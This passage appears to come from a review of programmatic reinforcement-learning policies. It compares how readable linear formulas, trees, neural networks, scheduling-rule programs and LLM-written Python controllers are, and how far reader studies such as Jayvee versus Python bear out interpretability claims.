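### Forty thousand programs in one language

Different forms of program are hard to compare because their implementations hide different amounts of work. In a 2025 study, Kohler and colleagues distilled about 40,000 programs from networks trained on classic control tasks, simulated robots and Atari games, then rewrote each program in plain, step-by-step Python to make the comparison fairer. The programs were linear formulas, axis-aligned trees, oblique trees and small neural networks. The researchers measured the time each program took to choose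 an action, as a proxy for the effort of working out one decision, and the size of its code in bytes, as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole program.

The rewriting made a large difference. Before it, programs of the same form scored almost the same even if one had many more parameters than another, because the work happened inside library code. After it, trees were faster than neural networks, but a small network could take up less space than a tree.

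No form was best on every task. The best trade-off between return and either measure came from a small neural network in the lunar-landing task and from a tree in Pong. Neural networks tended to get the highest returns across the classic control tasks, and trees tended to get them in the Atari games. Kohler and colleagues also fitted a model to predict the scores of good programs from features of the task, and the number of state variables was the most important feature. Reducing the number of variables a program reads may therefore matter as much as changing its form.

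The study involved no readers, and both measures can go wrong in predictable ways. Its example of a rewritten program, for mountain car, calculates a sum for each action and takes the action with the largest. Each sum consists of the weighted position, the weighted velocity and a constant:

| Action | Weight on position | Weight on velocity | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push left | 0.969 | −30.830 | 0.575 |
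| No push | −0.205 | 22.592 | −0.63 |
| Push right | −0.763 | 8.237 | 0.054 |

If the car's position is −0.5 and its velocity is 0.01, the sums are −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the car pushes right. Working this out by hand takes six multiplications, while Hein and colleagues' simplest equation takes none because it pushes in the direction of the velocity. A processor multiplies about as fast as it compares, so the difference in run time is much smaller than the difference in effort for a person. Size in bytes can overstate how hard a program is to read. The code calls the velocity s[1], and writing "velocity" instead makes the program easier to follow but adds four bytes each time.

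Kohler and colleagues argue that their measures lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies. This supports using the measures for rough comparisons between trees and networks, but doesn't validate them for choosing between two trees or for programs with loops, which the rewriting doesn't yet handle well.

### Scheduling rules as building blocks

ProRL, the system in *Scheduling That Speaks*, uses a language made for job-shop scheduling, where a factory schedules the steps of many jobs on shared machines. Each action is one of five established rules, such as "shortest processing time first". Each test compares a weighted sum of five concepts, such as the share of machines available, with zero. A program can nest these tests up to four deep.

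The search changes the structure of a program at random, tunes the weights of each version, and keeps the best. The figures below show how much longer the resulting schedules take than the best known ones:

| Method | 15 jobs, 15 machines | 100 jobs, 20 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Best single rule for each problem | 17.7% | 7.7% |
| Neural network choosing among the five rules | 17.0% | 7.1% |
| Neural network building whole schedules, best of 512 attempts | 6.5% | 2.1% |
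| ProRL program | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| Optimization solver, one hour | 0.02% | 3.9% |

ProRL's program does much better than a network that chooses among the same rules. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of training the network, because the reward arrives only when the schedule is complete. The result therefore shows that the program search worked well, but doesn't show that restricting the language improved performance. On small problems, the restriction may reduce performance. The solver, which can place each step freely, nearly matches the best known schedule, while ProRL can only switch between five rules.

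ProRL's programs may be hard to follow, though this has not yet been checked with readers. The paper's example has only two tests, but a reader may have to do ten multiplications to find out which rule applies. The search also trains on each scheduling problem separately, so a factory operator might have to read a new program for every new set of jobs. The paper reports that a language model could work out which concepts mattered most in the example, but that is much easier than predicting the program's decisions.

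### Python written by language models

Language models make it practical to search for control programs in Python, a language far too large for older methods to search without guidance. They have learned common programming patterns, so they tend to produce code that looks like code people write. In *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search*, a language model writes a Python program for a Karel task, and a converter translates it into Karel. The model can thus write in a language common in its training data, while the final program stays within Karel's small grammar.

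Some tasks need more than Karel can express. Rajabpour and colleagues designed a maze with few walls, where finding the shortest path requires a list of places still to explore, which Karel cannot store because it has no variables. The researchers had a language model repeatedly write and improve Python programs, and after 21 rounds it produced breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that explores the nearest cells first. The program had a perfect return on both the original 20-by-20 mazes and 100-by-100 ones, while a neural network with memory averaged about 0.1 on the larger mazes. This was a single run, and the algorithm relies on being able to examine distant cells without walking to them. Still, the result suggests that general languages can make programs easier to read, because a programmer who recognizes breadth-first search already knows what the code does.

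Two other systems use language models to evolve control code. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) also shows the model images of each program's behavior so that it can diagnose mistakes. It reports returns comparable to those of a strong neural-network method on two standard tasks. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) reports a lower average reward than neural networks. The first paper calls its programs transparent and the second claims superior interpretability, but neither paper's summary mentions a test with readers. Python's grammar doesn't keep code short or constants round, so a designer who uses Python has to add those requirements to the instructions or the score.

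### Reader studies from outside control

The best controlled evidence on languages comes from data processing. *Can a Domain-Specific Language Improve Program Structure Comprehension of Data Pipelines?* (Heltweg, Schwarz and Riehle, 2025) compared Python with Jayvee, a language for programs that download, clean and store data. Each of 57 master's students read one program in each language, in random order. For each program, they had to choose the steps it performed from a list and put them in the right order. The score was the share of listed steps they correctly identified as used or unused, with a deduction for each swap needed to correct the order.

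| | Jayvee | Python | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.002 |
| Median time | 252 s | 234 s | 0.546 |
| Median difficulty rating, 1 to 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.153 |

Students made fewer mistakes with Jayvee, and the other differences were not statistically significant. Ratings alone would have missed the benefit.

However, the task favoured Jayvee, because a Jayvee program begins with an ordered list of its steps, which is very close to the answer participants had to give. Several students said this overview helped, though at least one complained of having to go back and forth to find the details. A Python programmer could provide a similar overview by putting each step in a named function and calling the functions in order, but the Python programs in the study were plain scripts. The study may therefore have measured the benefit of enforced structure more than the benefit of special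 syntax.

The students had also learned Jayvee before the experiment, through two lectures and a programming exercise. At the start of the course, their median experience on a five-point scale was 1 for Jayvee and 4 for Python. The results provide little evidence about how people handle a language they have never seen, as an operator might have to when a controller arrives in an unfamiliar DSL. Heltweg and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in other fields, and specialized languages did better in most of them. In one, ecologists answered questions about simulation programs faster and more accurately in a language designed for their field than in C++. Their situation is closer to that of an engineer who knows the machine well but programs only occasionally.

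FlashFill++, Cambronero and colleagues' successor to FlashFill, combined more readable operators with renamed variables, so a preference for its code could come from the operators, the names or both. To isolate the effect of the operators, an experimenter would have to give all versions equally good names.

### Knowledge and complexity inside the primitives

Someone has to design a language before a search can use it, and its programs are short largely because the designer built knowledge into it. ProRL's five concepts and five rules come from decades of scheduling research. The racing language is built on the assumption that PID controllers are a good way to drive. Automatic methods, such as learning the libraries of subroutines discussed earlier, could take over some of this work. Krogmeier and Madhusudan study how to derive a whole language from sample problems. They prove that algorithms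 for this exist for a broad class of languages, but those algorithms are very complex. The goal is also a language that helps a search generalize from few examples, and people may not find such a language readable.

Built-in knowledge can also make a language look better than it is. Earlier papers reported that synthesized programs kept working on new tracks and larger grids where neural networks failed. In Karel, the program can sense only the cells next to the robot. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same limited view, along with its last action. The network kept a perfect score on 100-by-100 grids in four of five tasks, while an earlier program search method did so in two. The programs' reported advantage apparently came from what the designer let them sense.

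In racing, Verma and colleagues' programs finished new tracks on which their networks crashed. Rajabpour and colleagues trained new networks with a reward that gave less weight to speed. Only 13 of 30 learned to finish the easier training track, but about 70% of those 13 also finished each of two new tracks. Of the 15 trained on the harder track, 4 learned to finish it, and all 4 also finished both new tracks. Cautious driving may therefore explain much of the programs' success on new tracks, so a designer shouldn't count on a restricted language to make up for slower laps by handling new tracks better.

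Primitives can hide complexity as well as knowledge. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a racing language in which a whole PID controller is a single library call. Rewritten in that style, Verma and colleagues' acceleration program would look roughly like this:

```
if |track position| < 0.001:
    PID(engine speed, target 0.44, weights 3.97, 0.01, 48.79)
else:
    PID(engine speed, target 0.40, weights 3.97, 0.01, 48.79)
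```

This is much shorter than the original, and the difference between the two targets is easy to see. A control engineer would understand it immediately. Someone who doesn't know what a PID controller does would have to look it up, and would then have to understand the same weighted sum as before. Similarly, a MicroRTS attack order leaves the choice of route to code outside the program, so a reader won't find the reason for a bad route by reading the program.

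A comparison between languages should therefore include the definitions a reader has to learn, as well as the program itself. A specialized language is easier to justify in a factory with fifty controllers that use it than in a factory with one, because the engineers learn the definitions once and can then read all fifty programs.
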